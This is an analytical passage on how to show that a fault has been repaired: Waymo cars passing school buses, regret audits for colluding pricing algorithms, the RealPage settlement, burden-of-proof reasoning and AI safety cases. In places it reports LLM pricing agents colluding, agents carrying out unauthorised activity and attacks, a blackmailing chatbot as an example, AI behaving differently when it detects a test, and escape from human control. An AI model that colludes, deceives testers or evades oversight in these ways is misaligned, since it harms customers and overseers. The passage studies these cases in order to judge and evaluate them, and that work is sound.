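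At least one of the later incidents seems to have had a different cause from the fault described in the recall. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether the bus had its signals on. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The update could have worked as Waymo described and still not have prevented this. A test of the driving software alone would also have missed the problem, because the system that passed the bus included the assistant.

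Other causes may also have played a part before the recall. Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which suggests that some had done so earlier. Blad reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, although the faulty software did not reach most cars until mid-September. Blad does not date each violation, so it is unclear how many came before the fault.

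### What Waymo's data could support

Besides the removal claim in its recall filing, Waymo has made several claims about the updated cars' performance. Axios reported in December 2025 that the company considered its fixes sufficient to improve safety and would not suspend service around schools. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that in January the company said the updates had "meaningfully improved" the cars' performance. This is a claim about how often the cars fail, but it includes no failure rate, and Austin's counts neither confirm nor refute it.

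CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo also repeated its claim to do better than human drivers. If Austin's totals of 24 violations by Waymo cars and more than 7,000 by all vehicles cover the same months, Waymo committed about 0.3% of the violations. Its cars then did better than other drivers only if they accounted for more than 0.3% of encounters with stopped school buses, and nobody has published their actual share. If the 7,000 covers a full year, the threshold is closer to 0.7%.

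An Austin police official told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people cited in the first half of the school year were not cited again, whereas Waymo had 24 violations. Waymo's repeat violations show that the first citation did not end the problem. The comparison does not show whether Waymo or human drivers are safer per encounter, because a single driver may meet a stopped bus only occasionally, while Waymo's whole fleet runs the same software and meets many more.

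In November 2026, Waymo reported no citations since March, which gives a rough upper bound on how often its cars commit violations around school buses. The company had said earlier that its cars encountered school buses thousands of times a week across the country. If that means 2,000 times a week, and about 20 weeks of school fell between the end of March and early November, the cars had about 40,000 encounters. If none involved a violation, the upper bound would be 0.0075% of encounters, or about one violation every seven weeks.

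That calculation assumes that every violation would have led to a citation. If only a quarter would have, the upper bound rises to 0.03%, or about four violations in the same seven weeks. The months without a citation are still better evidence than Waymo had in January, but they came long after the November 2025 update, so later changes to the software or to how remote assistants work could explain them.

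NHTSA has an open query covering 2,895 vehicles and has not yet decided whether the repair worked. Most of the incidents it has identified came after the update, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is not public. If NHTSA's count includes the 12 citations in Waymo's filing, at least 13 incidents followed the update. This majority does not by itself show that the rate stayed the same, because the period after the update may have been longer and included more encounters with school buses.

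The NTSB's investigation is also unfinished. CBS News reported in January 2026 that it could take 12 to 14 months. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them.

Waymo could provide much stronger evidence by publishing the number of encounters with stopped school buses for each software version and letting an outsider check a random sample of the recordings. That sample should include encounters that led to no citation and those in which the car requested remote assistance.

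## A worked case: pricing algorithms that collude

No single price can show that a seller colluded in the way that a video can show that a car passed a stopped school bus. The same price may be competitive for a seller with high costs and collusive for one with low costs. Anyone judging whether a pricing algorithm has stopped colluding therefore has to work out what the seller would have charged under competition. Economists have proposed several ways to do this, but in a recent American case a government accepted something else.

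### High prices without an agreement

A competitive seller charges whatever earns it the most, given its rivals' prices. Economists call prices above the resulting level *supracompetitive*. Suppose a seller makes each unit for 1, charges 4 and sells 10 units a week, for a profit of 30. If it cut its price to 3 and its rival's price stayed the same, it would sell 18 units and earn 36. But if the rival then cut its price too, and the seller earned only 24 in each of the next two weeks, it would make 84 over the three weeks instead of 90. Two sellers who expect this kind of punishment can both keep their prices high without communicating.

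In 2020 Calvano and co-authors reported that simple learning programs could reach prices above the competitive level by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price, usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random. Hartline, Long and Zhang recount in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) that the programs were told only to maximise their own profits in a repeated market. The programs learned to start and sustain the higher prices, with a pattern of reward and punishment that Klein later found in a similar experiment.

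Other researchers dispute this interpretation. Den Boer and others examined the same algorithm and concluded that the simulations were not enough to show that such programs systematically learn collusive strategies. Abada and Lambin found that seemingly collusive prices could arise because the programs explored too little. The dispute matters for a repair because better exploration might fix prices caused by too little exploration but leave a learned habit of punishment in place.

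Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, give an example of high prices without punishment. They simulated two sellers with unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, who chose among 19 prices from 0.05 to 0.95. In each of a million rounds, a buyer placed a random value between 0 and 1 on each seller's product and took the better deal, if either was worth its price. Over 100 runs of the simulation, the sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, while the most profitable competitive outcome was 0.50 and 0.55. Their profits were only 6–7% higher than under competition.

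These programs kept no record of their rival's prices, so they could not have learned to punish a price cut as such. The high prices came from errors in their profit estimates.

Language models can also collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, report that pricing agents built on these models quickly reached prices and profits above competitive levels. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions substantially affected how high prices went, and the agents' concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the subject of their study as collusive outcomes that no human designed.

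### Why the price alone settles little

If the seller in the first example has a unit cost of 2 instead of 1, it earns 20 at a price of 4 and only 18 at a price of 3, so charging 4 is the competitive choice. An outsider who sees only the price cannot tell the two cases apart.

Prices that move together are weak evidence of collusion. Hotels in a business district may all charge more during the week because they know demand is higher then. Hartline and colleagues argue that no reasonable definition of collusion could include this.

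A lower price after a repair is just as ambiguous. In the simulated market, a repair that brought the prices down to 0.55 and 0.60 would remove only half of the excess. Prices can also fall because costs have fallen or customers have left, and a colluding algorithm would probably lower its prices then too. Conversely, prices could rise after a successful repair because costs have risen.

### Measuring regret

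Hartline and colleagues propose auditing a seller's records for *regret*, the extra profit it could have made by switching to a better price if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. A competitive seller should have little regret once it has learned the market. A colluding seller has more, because it keeps passing up the extra profit from undercutting its rival.

In the first example, the seller's regret is 36 − 30 = 6 if its unit cost is 1, and zero if its unit cost is 2. The two prices are equally profitable at a unit cost of 1.75, so charging 4 is competitive only if the cost is at least that high.

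A regulator seldom knows a seller's exact cost, but may be able to bound it. The seller passes if at least one cost within those bounds makes its conduct competitive. If the regulator can show that the cost lies between 1 and 1.5, the lowest possible regret is 2, at a cost of 1.5, so no cost in that range makes the seller's price competitive. If the range extends to 2, it includes a cost that does, and the seller passes.

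For a seller with unit cost c over T rounds, the formula for average regret is

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [(σ(p) − c) · x(σ(p)) − (p − c) · x(p)],

where p is the price in each round and x(p) is the quantity the seller would sell at that price in that round. The rule σ replaces each price the seller used with another, or leaves it alone. The *plausible regret* is the lowest value of R(c) for any cost in the regulator's range.

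The rule can replace each price separately, which is essential. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which the first of the two simulated sellers can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. The second seller also charges 0.66. By the formula, the first seller earns about 0.178 a round, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn from the best single price. A test that compared its profit only with single prices would therefore find no regret. But if the seller kept the 0.30 and replaced the 0.66 with 0.60, it would earn about 0.191.

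### The data and the sample size

The main difficulty is that nobody sees how much a seller would have sold at a price it did not charge. The audit therefore requires some randomness in the seller's prices. In every round the seller records the probability it gave to each possible price, the price it drew, and the quantity it sold. The regulator does not need the algorithm's code or any records from rivals.

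Suppose the seller has a 5% chance of charging a price of 3 each week, and sells 18 units whenever it does. The regulator counts each of those weeks as 18 / 0.05 = 360 units and every other week as zero, which gives the correct average of 18. The estimate is noisy for rare prices because it then depends heavily on a few weeks.

The regulator adds a margin of error to the estimated plausible regret, and the seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the target level of regret. A sufficient number of rounds is

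T = 2 ln(2k²/α) · (kP/r)² · (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest of them, π is the smallest probability the seller ever gives to a price, and α is the accepted chance of error. With this much data, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α. One whose plausible regret is at least 2r fails with the same probability.

The test can require trillions of rounds. Suppose a seller has ten possible prices up to 1 and prices at random in 1% of rounds, so that each price has a probability of at least 0.1%. For a target regret of 0.01 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 17 trillion rounds. Even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would need about 4 trillion, because the pass rule includes the margin of error. Pricing at random more often would shorten the test, but random prices lose money and so add to the seller's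 regret.

Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is large and say the method suits online markets with very frequent sales. They leave finding a less demanding test as an open problem. Their framework precisely defines what a seller would have to show, but few sellers could currently meet its formal standard of evidence.

### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 method fails any seller that never uses some of the possible prices, even a competitive one, such as a shop that always charges 2.99 instead of 3.00. The 2025 refinement assumes the worst about the unused prices, so such sellers can pass.

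A seller cannot improve its result by avoiding the prices that would expose it. Suppose the seller in the first example never charged 3 but sometimes charged 2, and sold 20 units when it did. It would sell at most 20 at 3, so the regulator assumes that it would have sold 20. With a unit cost of 1, its calculated regret is then 10 instead of the true 6. If the seller had never charged less than 4, the regulator would assume the highest possible demand at 3.

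The refined method also works without the exact probabilities if the algorithm changes them slowly. The regulator then estimates them from how often each price appeared over a period. How to check from the data that an algorithm changes them slowly is another open question.

### How a colluding seller could pass

The most practical weakness is that the result depends on which costs the regulator considers plausible. In the simulation with two Q-learning sellers, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, so it would fail with an example threshold of 0.006. But at an assumed cost of 0.3, its estimated regret was only about 0.003, so it would pass if the regulator considered that cost plausible. This could happen without anyone lying about the cost, because the algorithm had found prices that would have been competitive for a product that cost more to make.

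That comparison left out the formal margin of error. If the sellers spread their random prices evenly, the formula gives a margin of about 150 after a million rounds, even though no price in the market exceeds 0.95. No seller could have passed the full test on that much data, so the simulation illustrates the problem with costs but does not show that the audit would work in practice.

A more theoretical objection is that prices can exceed the competitive level even when an algorithm has little regret. Arunachaleswaran and others constructed a case in which one seller uses a low-regret algorithm and its rival exploits that algorithm to raise both sellers' prices. Hartline and colleagues reply that the rival would have high regret and fail the audit, and that the two sellers cannot both have vanishing regret, in the sense used here, while keeping prices above the competitive level. This reply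 is sound if the regulator audits both sellers. If it audits only the repaired seller, a pass is much weaker evidence about what customers pay.

The reply fails under the weaker measure, which compares a seller's profit only with what single fixed prices would have earned. Hartline and colleagues constructed a market in which both sellers have vanishing regret by that measure but charge prices above the competitive level in a substantial share of rounds. A seller that reports "low regret" should therefore say which kind it measured.

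The audit's definition of collusion also includes some conduct that American courts currently allow. For example, a seller might not cut its price simply because it expects its rival not to either. Courts have generally required an agreement before they call this illegal. In a 1988 case, Judge Breyer doubted that any court could order a firm to set prices without considering how competitors would react. Hartline and colleagues answer that algorithms which pass the audit already exist, so a law could require sellers to use them at little cost. This is an argument for changing the law, and a seller that fails the audit has not necessarily broken the current one.

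An algorithm can also fail the audit without colluding, because pricing badly produces high regret too. Hartline and colleagues do not think this matters for a general rule, since sellers have no good reason to use a bad algorithm. It matters more for a repair, because a developer could end the collusion and still fail the audit if the new algorithm has not yet learned to price well.

Finally, the audit measures what happened in one period, not the algorithm's disposition. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. If the seller ends up running the competitive one, it passes, even if the regulator knows about the coin. They argue that observed data alone could never support a verdict on the algorithm itself. A pass is therefore closer to a test claim than to a removal claim, and they suggest that sellers should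 have to keep passing.

### Cutting a price to see what happens

Another way to look for collusion is to lower one seller's price and watch how its rival responds. This tests directly for the punishment that may be keeping prices high. A competitive rival may also cut its price because it has lost customers, so a cut alone does not show collusion. It is more suspicious if the rival cuts further than its own short-term profit would justify, or keeps its price low after the first seller has raised its own back up, before both return to the old high level.

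To recognise an excessive response, the tester needs to know the most profitable one, which again depends on the rival's costs. The test can also miss prices that are above the competitive level but do not depend on punishment. The Q-learning sellers in the 2025 simulation priced about 20% above that level, but they never saw each other's prices, so they would probably show no deliberate retaliation.

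A tester can try this on a copy of the algorithm or in the real market. Hartline and colleagues are sceptical of simulated tests because they can cover only a small share of possible market conditions. They also cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a warning that a developer may hide the bad behaviour from the test. An experiment in the real market avoids some of these problems, but a short price cut could start a price war or teach the algorithms something new, which would change the behaviour under test.

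The tester can judge a repair by making the same price cuts against the old and new algorithms, starting from the same market conditions. If the old algorithm punishes the cuts and the new one does not, the repair has probably changed the strategy.

### Looking at who adopted the software

The economist Joseph Harrington has studied competitors that buy their pricing software from the same supplier. Hartline and colleagues, citing him, say that current law already forbids a third party to coordinate sellers on an algorithm known to produce prices above the competitive level. An investigator can therefore look for coordination in the decision to adopt the software, instead of in each price it sets. Adoption would be suspicious if it made sense for each seller only because its rivals were adopting the software too.

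Price evidence can contribute to such a case. Assad and others found that prices at German petrol stations rose substantially in two-firm markets after both firms switched to algorithmic pricing. But each firm could have switched for its own reasons, so the rise does not show that they coordinated.

A test of how sellers came to use pricing software is poorly suited to judging a repair, because a later update cannot change how they came to use it. Ending an agreement does not necessarily lower prices either, because the algorithms may keep setting the prices they have learned to set.

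### Safe tests

To avoid punishing firms for honest competition, Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner favour what they call *safe tests*, which competitive firms pass with high probability. In a related study of procurement auctions, Chassang and others used all the firms' bids to test whether the bidding could be competitive, allowing each firm's costs to change from one auction to the next.

A safe test, meaning one that competitive sellers rarely fail, is more useful for catching collusion than for clearing a seller. Suppose 99% of competitive sellers pass, along with 60% of colluding ones. Starting from even odds, a fail raises the probability of collusion to about 98%, but a pass lowers it only to about 38%. Customers would also need to know how often colluding sellers fail.

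The regret audit is meant to protect both groups, since it also limits how often sellers with high plausible regret can pass. The original version did not protect competitive sellers that had never tried some of the prices. These sellers had to add random pricing before they could pass.

Chassang and Ortner also propose a repair, in which the seller attaches a monitoring program, or *pricing wrapper*, to its algorithm so that the two together have low regret. As with the filter that deletes the word "goblin", a judge could check the wrapper instead of the algorithm, and would have to confirm that it runs on every price and that the seller cannot switch it off.

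### What a repaired seller would have to show

To use the regret audit, a seller would have to start keeping records before the repair. For each round, these should include the probability of every price, the price drawn, the quantity sold, and the exact version of the algorithm. Hartline and colleagues note that cryptography can prove that the price was drawn from the stated probabilities. They also suggest requiring third-party software to log the cost each seller enters, which would narrow the cost range.

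The seller then has to change something that could plausibly have caused the high prices. It could switch to an algorithm with a proven limit on regret, add a wrapper, or retrain a model that relied on rivals' private data. With a language model, rewording the instructions may lower prices, but Fish and colleagues' results suggest that another small rewording could raise them again. The tester should therefore try many versions of the instructions, including those used when prices were high.

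Before auditing the new algorithm, the regulator should audit the old one as a positive control, with the same threshold and cost range. In the simulation, the old algorithm, which colludes, would pass with an estimated regret of 0.003 if the cost range reached 0.3. A score of 0.003 for the new algorithm would then be no evidence of a repair. With the cost fixed at 0.1, the old algorithm scores 0.012, so a score of 0.003 for the new one would be some evidence of a repair.

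This control is not always available. If the old algorithm never tried lower prices, its records cannot show how much profit it gave up. Running it again with random prices would provide the data but might expose real customers to more collusion. A simulated market, if realistic enough, would provide the data without that harm.

The seller's main rivals should go through the same audit, because low regret for one seller does not guarantee competitive prices. The seller and its rivals should all keep recording afterwards, because an algorithm that continues to learn can return to high prices without anyone changing its code.

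### The RealPage settlement

RealPage is the largest supplier of commercial rent-setting software for apartment buildings in the United States. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and added six landlord companies as defendants in January 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the complaint alleged that competing landlords shared private data through the software and agreed to use it to align their prices. The data included signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The software also had rules that tended to push rents up. For example, it could recommend a rent above a ceiling based on competitors' rents, but not one below the corresponding floor.

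The allegation resembles a claim of coordinated adoption. The complaint said that RealPage and the landlords knew the software was designed to align prices, and it quoted their phrase about a rising tide. The department's filing on a September 2026 settlement with Pinnacle, one of the landlords, also says that landlords agreed with RealPage to align prices by adopting its software and understood the likely effect.

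The Department of Justice and RealPage filed a settlement in November 2025, without a trial or any admission by the company. Nobody had to prove that the alleged collusion had stopped. The department said that settling avoided the time, cost and uncertainty of a full trial. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) specifies what the software may do and what data it may use, but sets no target for rents and no test of whether they have become competitive.

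| What RealPage must do | What an inspector can check | What could still keep rents high |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using other owners' private data to recommend a rent, with narrow exceptions | The code and the data it receives | Public asking rents, which remain available |
| Retrain its models so that any such data is at least 12 months old and not from active leases | Training records | Patterns learned from older data |
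| Let recommendations fall below the floor by as much as they can exceed the ceiling | The code and each landlord's settings | Landlords who choose similar settings |
| Stop rewarding landlords for accepting recommendations | Contracts and interviews | Landlords who accept them anyway |

These terms are much easier to check than a claim that prices are competitive. A monitor, chosen by the department and paid by RealPage, can inspect the code and training records, interview staff and hire experts. RealPage's chief lawyer must certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The retraining requirement comes closest to a removal claim, because it changes what the models learn from, not just what they output.

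A regret audit would have been impractical because the formula requires trillions of rounds, and a building with 300 flats and one-year leases has only about 300 lease signings a year. Landlords would also have had to offer some rents at random.

But compliance with these terms would not show that the software prices competitively. The Q-learning sellers in the simulation used only their own prices and sales, so they would have satisfied a ban on sharing private data and still charged too much. The settlement deals with the shared information and the features favouring increases that were described in the complaint. If rents were high for some other reason, RealPage could comply fully without lowering them.

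It is also unclear how much the settlement changed. Bisnow, a property news site, reported that RealPage told customers on the day of the announcement that it already met nearly all the terms. The company may have fixed the software earlier, or the terms may have required little change. Comparing the software's recommendations for the same buildings and dates before and after each change would help show which. The judgment does not require that comparison, although the monitor's access to the code might make it possible.

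In a statement published by RealPage, the company's lawyer denied wrongdoing and welcomed the department's willingness to "bless the legality" of its product changes. That claim about the new software's legality does not establish what the old software did or whether rents are now competitive, and the judgment contains no findings on either point.

The American Antitrust Institute critically examined the proposed settlement during the public comment period (*AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage*, 2026). The department received eight comments and stood by the settlement (*Response to Public Comments*, 2026). In May 2026, Dixon reported that a federal judge had approved it (*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The court had only to decide whether the settlement was within the public interest, not whether it was the best remedy. WSOC-TV, a Charlotte television station,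 reported that North Carolina's own case was continuing.

The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. The monitor serves for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. The monitor's reports go to the department and are generally confidential, so tenants and outside researchers may never see the evidence of compliance.

The settlement also lets the department ask the court for further measures, for five years, if it decides that the judgment has not fully redressed the alleged violations. The department would have to show a reasonable probability of this, on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, but it would not have to show that RealPage had broken any of the terms.

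## Who has to prove it, and to what standard

RealPage and the Justice Department settled without anyone proving whether the alleged collusion had stopped. Without a settlement, a regulator, court or customer has to decide from incomplete evidence, and the outcome can depend on which side has the burden of proof.

### Producing evidence and persuading

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The *burden of production* is the duty to present evidence. The party with the *burden of persuasion* loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be for that party to win. A court can order a carmaker to hand over its driving logs and still require the injured person to prove from them that the car was at fault.

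Suppose a repaired chatbot is allowed to misbehave in at most 0.1% of its replies, and a tester whom both sides trust runs 3,000 independent trials. At 95% confidence, the developer can show that the rate is below 0.1% only if the tester finds no misbehaviour, and an accuser can show that it is above 0.1% only if the tester finds at least seven instances. If the tester finds between one and six, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of persuasion loses.

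That happens often. A system with half the permitted rate would produce one to six instances 78% of the time, and a system with twice the permitted rate would do so 60% of the time. More trials would narrow the range of true rates that usually lead to this outcome, but they take time and money.

### When to clear a system

Decision theory offers a way to set the standard. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the behaviour persists. Let L1 be the loss from false clearance, and L2 the loss from blocking a system that is in fact sound. Clearing the system has an expected loss of pL1, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p)L2. Clearing is better when

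pL1 < (1 − p)L2, which means p < L2 / (L1 + L2).

If the two losses are equal, the cut-off is 50%, which matches the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". Criminal courts treat convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one. William Blackstone, an English judge, wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio means convicting only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

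In a hypothetical case, two repaired chatbots have the same test results. Each would give a million replies before anyone noticed a failed repair, which would leave the fault in 0.5% of replies, or 5,000 of them. The first chatbot's fault is to misquote an airline's baggage fee, which costs the customer €40. The second chatbot's fault is to give wrong advice about medicines, at an average cost of €40,000. Blocking either chatbot would cost €1 million if its repair had worked. For each chatbot, the tester starts with even odds that the repair worked and then sees 500 trials without a fault.

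| | Baggage fees | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| L1, loss from false clearance | €0.2 million | €200 million |
| L2, loss from blocking a sound system | €1 million | €1 million |
| Clear if the probability of persistence is below | 83% | 0.5% |
| Probability after 500 clean trials | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Decision | Clear | Block |
| Clean trials needed | None | About 1,060 |

The baggage chatbot could have gone back into use without a test, because even odds that the repair had worked were already good enough. The medicines chatbot needs roughly twice as many clean trials as it had. If a failed repair left the fault at a rate of only 0.01%, the fault would be harder to find but do less damage. L1 would fall to €4 million, the cut-off would rise to 20%, and the tester would need about 13,900 clean trials.

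Sometimes no number of trials is enough. Suppose that, before testing, the tester thinks there is a 2% chance that the medicines chatbot has a fault that never shows under test conditions. Clean trials can rule out every other kind of failed repair, but the probability of this fault would still be about 4%, far above the 0.5% cut-off. The developer would need another kind of evidence or have to reduce the possible loss.

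Monitoring can reduce the amount of testing needed. If the developer could detect the medicines fault and withdraw the chatbot after 50 incidents, L1 would fall to €2 million and the cut-off would rise to 33%. The original 500 clean trials would then be enough. This works only if the monitoring would catch the fault and the harm builds up over many small incidents, so it doesn't help if the first incident is a catastrophe.

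The formula leaves out who bears each loss. A developer loses revenue when someone blocks a sound system, while strangers may suffer most of the harm from a false clearance. If the developer applies the formula to its own losses only, it will set the cut-off too high. The formula also needs a starting probability, and the parties will probably disagree about it.

### The case for making the developer show safety

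Affirmative safety means showing proactively that a developer's activities keep risks below acceptable limits. The 2024 paper *Affirmative safety* proposes that a regulator name the risks and set the limits, and that the developer then be required to show it meets them. The paper's example limit for an AI system escaping human control is a 1 in 100,000 chance. By the reasoning above, that limit suits a harm about 100,000 times as bad as blocking a safe system.

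Nuclear regulation already puts the burden of proof on the designer. *Affirmative safety* notes that the designer of an American reactor must show that core damage is expected less often than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can watch one reactor for that long, so engineers estimate the frequency by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts with a model of how accidents develop. They know much more about how those parts interact than anyone knows about how the parameters of a language model do.

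The best argument for making the developer show that its system is safe is that the developer then benefits from inventing better tests. If outside evaluators have to find danger instead, the developer benefits when its system is hard to inspect, because a search that finds nothing counts in its favour. The developer also has the training data, the old version of the system and the engineers who made the repair.

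Supporters often cite American drug approval, in which a company has to show regulators that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, rather than patients having to show that it is dangerous. But the company does not have to rule out every possible harm. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in a trial of 3,000 people. Regulators approve drugs on such evidence and keep watching for harm afterwards.

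Critics answer that drug regulators have sometimes kept safe and useful medicines from patients, and that the delay harmed them. The analogy also has technical weaknesses. An AI system may behave differently when it detects a test, which a drug cannot do. Regulators also approve a drug for particular illnesses, while people use a chatbot for almost anything.

A more basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to show that an advanced model is safe, so the requirement would amount to a ban. *Affirmative safety* partly concedes the premise, reporting in 2024 that no research on models' detailed workings had yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Barnett and Thiergart accept the consequence and would have development stop if a developer cannot justify its assumptions. They think developers may be able to justify their assumptions about misuse by people,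 but see no current way to justify several of those needed for systems that act on their own.

For most repairs the objection is weaker, because the claim is much narrower than "this model is safe". The developer of the medicines chatbot could meet its burden of proof with about 1,060 clean held-out trials, a grader of known sensitivity, positive controls that fail the same test, and evidence that the chatbot behaves in the test as it does with patients. For suspected deception, *Affirmative safety* suggests a harder test. The developer would have to pick out the deceptive models from a group of perhaps 100, using only cases where all the models give identical outputs.

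A strict burden of proof can also help careless developers if it applies only to careful ones. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI made this argument in November 2026 when it called for industry-wide standards, citing the competitive disadvantage of having paused its own training in September. This is a reason to impose the burden on every developer at once, although a national regulator cannot impose it on developers abroad.

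### The case for making the accuser show harm

People accused of crimes do not have to prove their innocence, partly because accusations are easy to make and some negatives are impossible to prove. A developer can object on similar grounds to having to prove that its model has stopped a behaviour. If it runs 3,000 trials and the behaviour never appears, a critic can ask for 30,000, then for trials in another language, then for proof that the model was not suppressing the behaviour just for the tests. A rival could use such demands to keep a sound product off the market.

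Too much caution also harms people. Keeping driverless cars off the road stops them from passing stopped school buses, but also from replacing drunk drivers. In competition law, punishing sellers for honest pricing could discourage the price cuts that the law is meant to protect, so some economists favour tests that competitive firms rarely fail.

The comparison with criminal trials is limited because Blackstone's ratio reflects the severity of punishing an innocent person. Withholding a product until its maker has tested it is a lesser harm, and if the product is dangerous, releasing it may be the greater harm. The complaint about endless demands is stronger, but the judge can leave the burden of proof where it is and answer the complaint by fixing the threshold rate, the population and the confidence level before testing. A critic who later wants another language tested must show that it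 was already part of that population.

An accuser can also meet the burden of proof with a finite amount of evidence. One verified violation is enough to refute the claim that a car will never pass a stopped school bus. To refute a claim about a rate, the accuser needs a count, such as the seven instances in 3,000 trials, and enough access to run that many trials. A parent with one video, or a tenant who sees only her own rent, cannot get that count. Putting the burden of persuasion on such people without giving them access to the evidence decides most cases in the developer's favour before they start.

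### The case for shifting the burden after misconduct

One compromise is to place the burden of proof on the accuser at first, then move it to the developer once someone has proved an instance of the target behaviour. The developer then has to show that the repair worked. This spares the accuser an impossible search and protects developers with no record of the behaviour from open-ended suspicion.

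Past misconduct is relevant evidence because it shows that the system, or the process that produced it, could generate the behaviour. In the medicines example, a tester who was 90% sure the fault remained, perhaps because an earlier repair had failed, would need about 1,500 clean trials instead of 1,060.

If the tester has already raised the starting probability in that calculation because of the misconduct, demanding a stricter standard for the same reason counts the misconduct twice. The better reason for shifting the burden to the developer is that the developer can rerun the old version, search its own records and change the system, while most accusers can do none of these things. This supports shifting the burden of production in particular. It applies just as strongly before any misconduct, though without some sign of a fault nobody knows which records to ask for.

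Another objection is that shifting the burden could punish developers for disclosing incidents. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If each disclosure brought a heavier burden, other developers might not look as hard for incidents. A regulator could reduce this problem by shifting the burden regardless of how an incident came to light, and adding penalties if the developer had concealed it.

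The burden of proof shifted to the developer should be limited in scope and time. A developer that has repaired a blackmailing system should have to show that the blackmail has stopped, but not that the system has no other faults. Comparing the old and new versions on fresh cases would provide much of that proof, and random checks in real use over a fixed period could provide the rest. If the checks find more blackmail, the period starts again.

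### Disclosure and presumptions in European law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive combines these positions. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It governs compensation for people harmed by defective products, so it does not determine whether a developer may release a repaired system.

The injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. But once they have presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

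A court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in reasonably foreseeable use. The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely but would still find it excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

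Suppose the medicines chatbot, after its repair, gives advice that puts a patient in hospital. If she sues, she can ask the court to order the company to disclose its test records, version history and graders' instructions, so she does not have to find the fault among billions of parameters. If the company refuses to comply with the order, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise. A company that kept no test records would find that difficult, so developers benefit from collecting evidence before anyone sues.

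The presumption for complex products could be important for language models, but courts will have to decide what counts as "excessive difficulty" and what a repair record shows. For example, the repaired version passing a test would be weak evidence against a claim that the old version hurt someone.

American states are trying other approaches. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An audit requirement makes a developer show its evidence to someone else, but it shifts the burden of persuasion only if the law also specifies what happens when the auditor cannot tell whether a system is safe. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked the court for a temporary injunction against deploying new models without external safety verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Such an injunction would put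 the burden on a single developer before any trial.

### Safety cases

A developer with the burden of persuasion can set out its evidence in a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing advanced models as well as deploying them, and uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk.

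A safety case for a repair would start with one main claim, for example that an agent now leaks private information in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. It would then list the supporting claims that the evidence depends on: the test tasks resemble real ones, the grader catches most leaks, the agent does not behave better just because it recognises the test, and users have the version that the tester examined. Each supporting claim needs its own evidence. A reader can then challenge one step without disputing the whole argument.

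Declaring the assumptions also shows how quickly doubt can build up. If a case depends on five independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is only 77%. To be 99.5% sure of all five, the developer would need to be 99.9% sure of each. If an assumption fails, the case may no longer show that the behaviour has stopped, even if it has. Barnett and Thiergart would let developers continue work on high-risk systems only if there were a very high probability that the assumptions hold.

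OpenAI adopted a version of the idea after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company says structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

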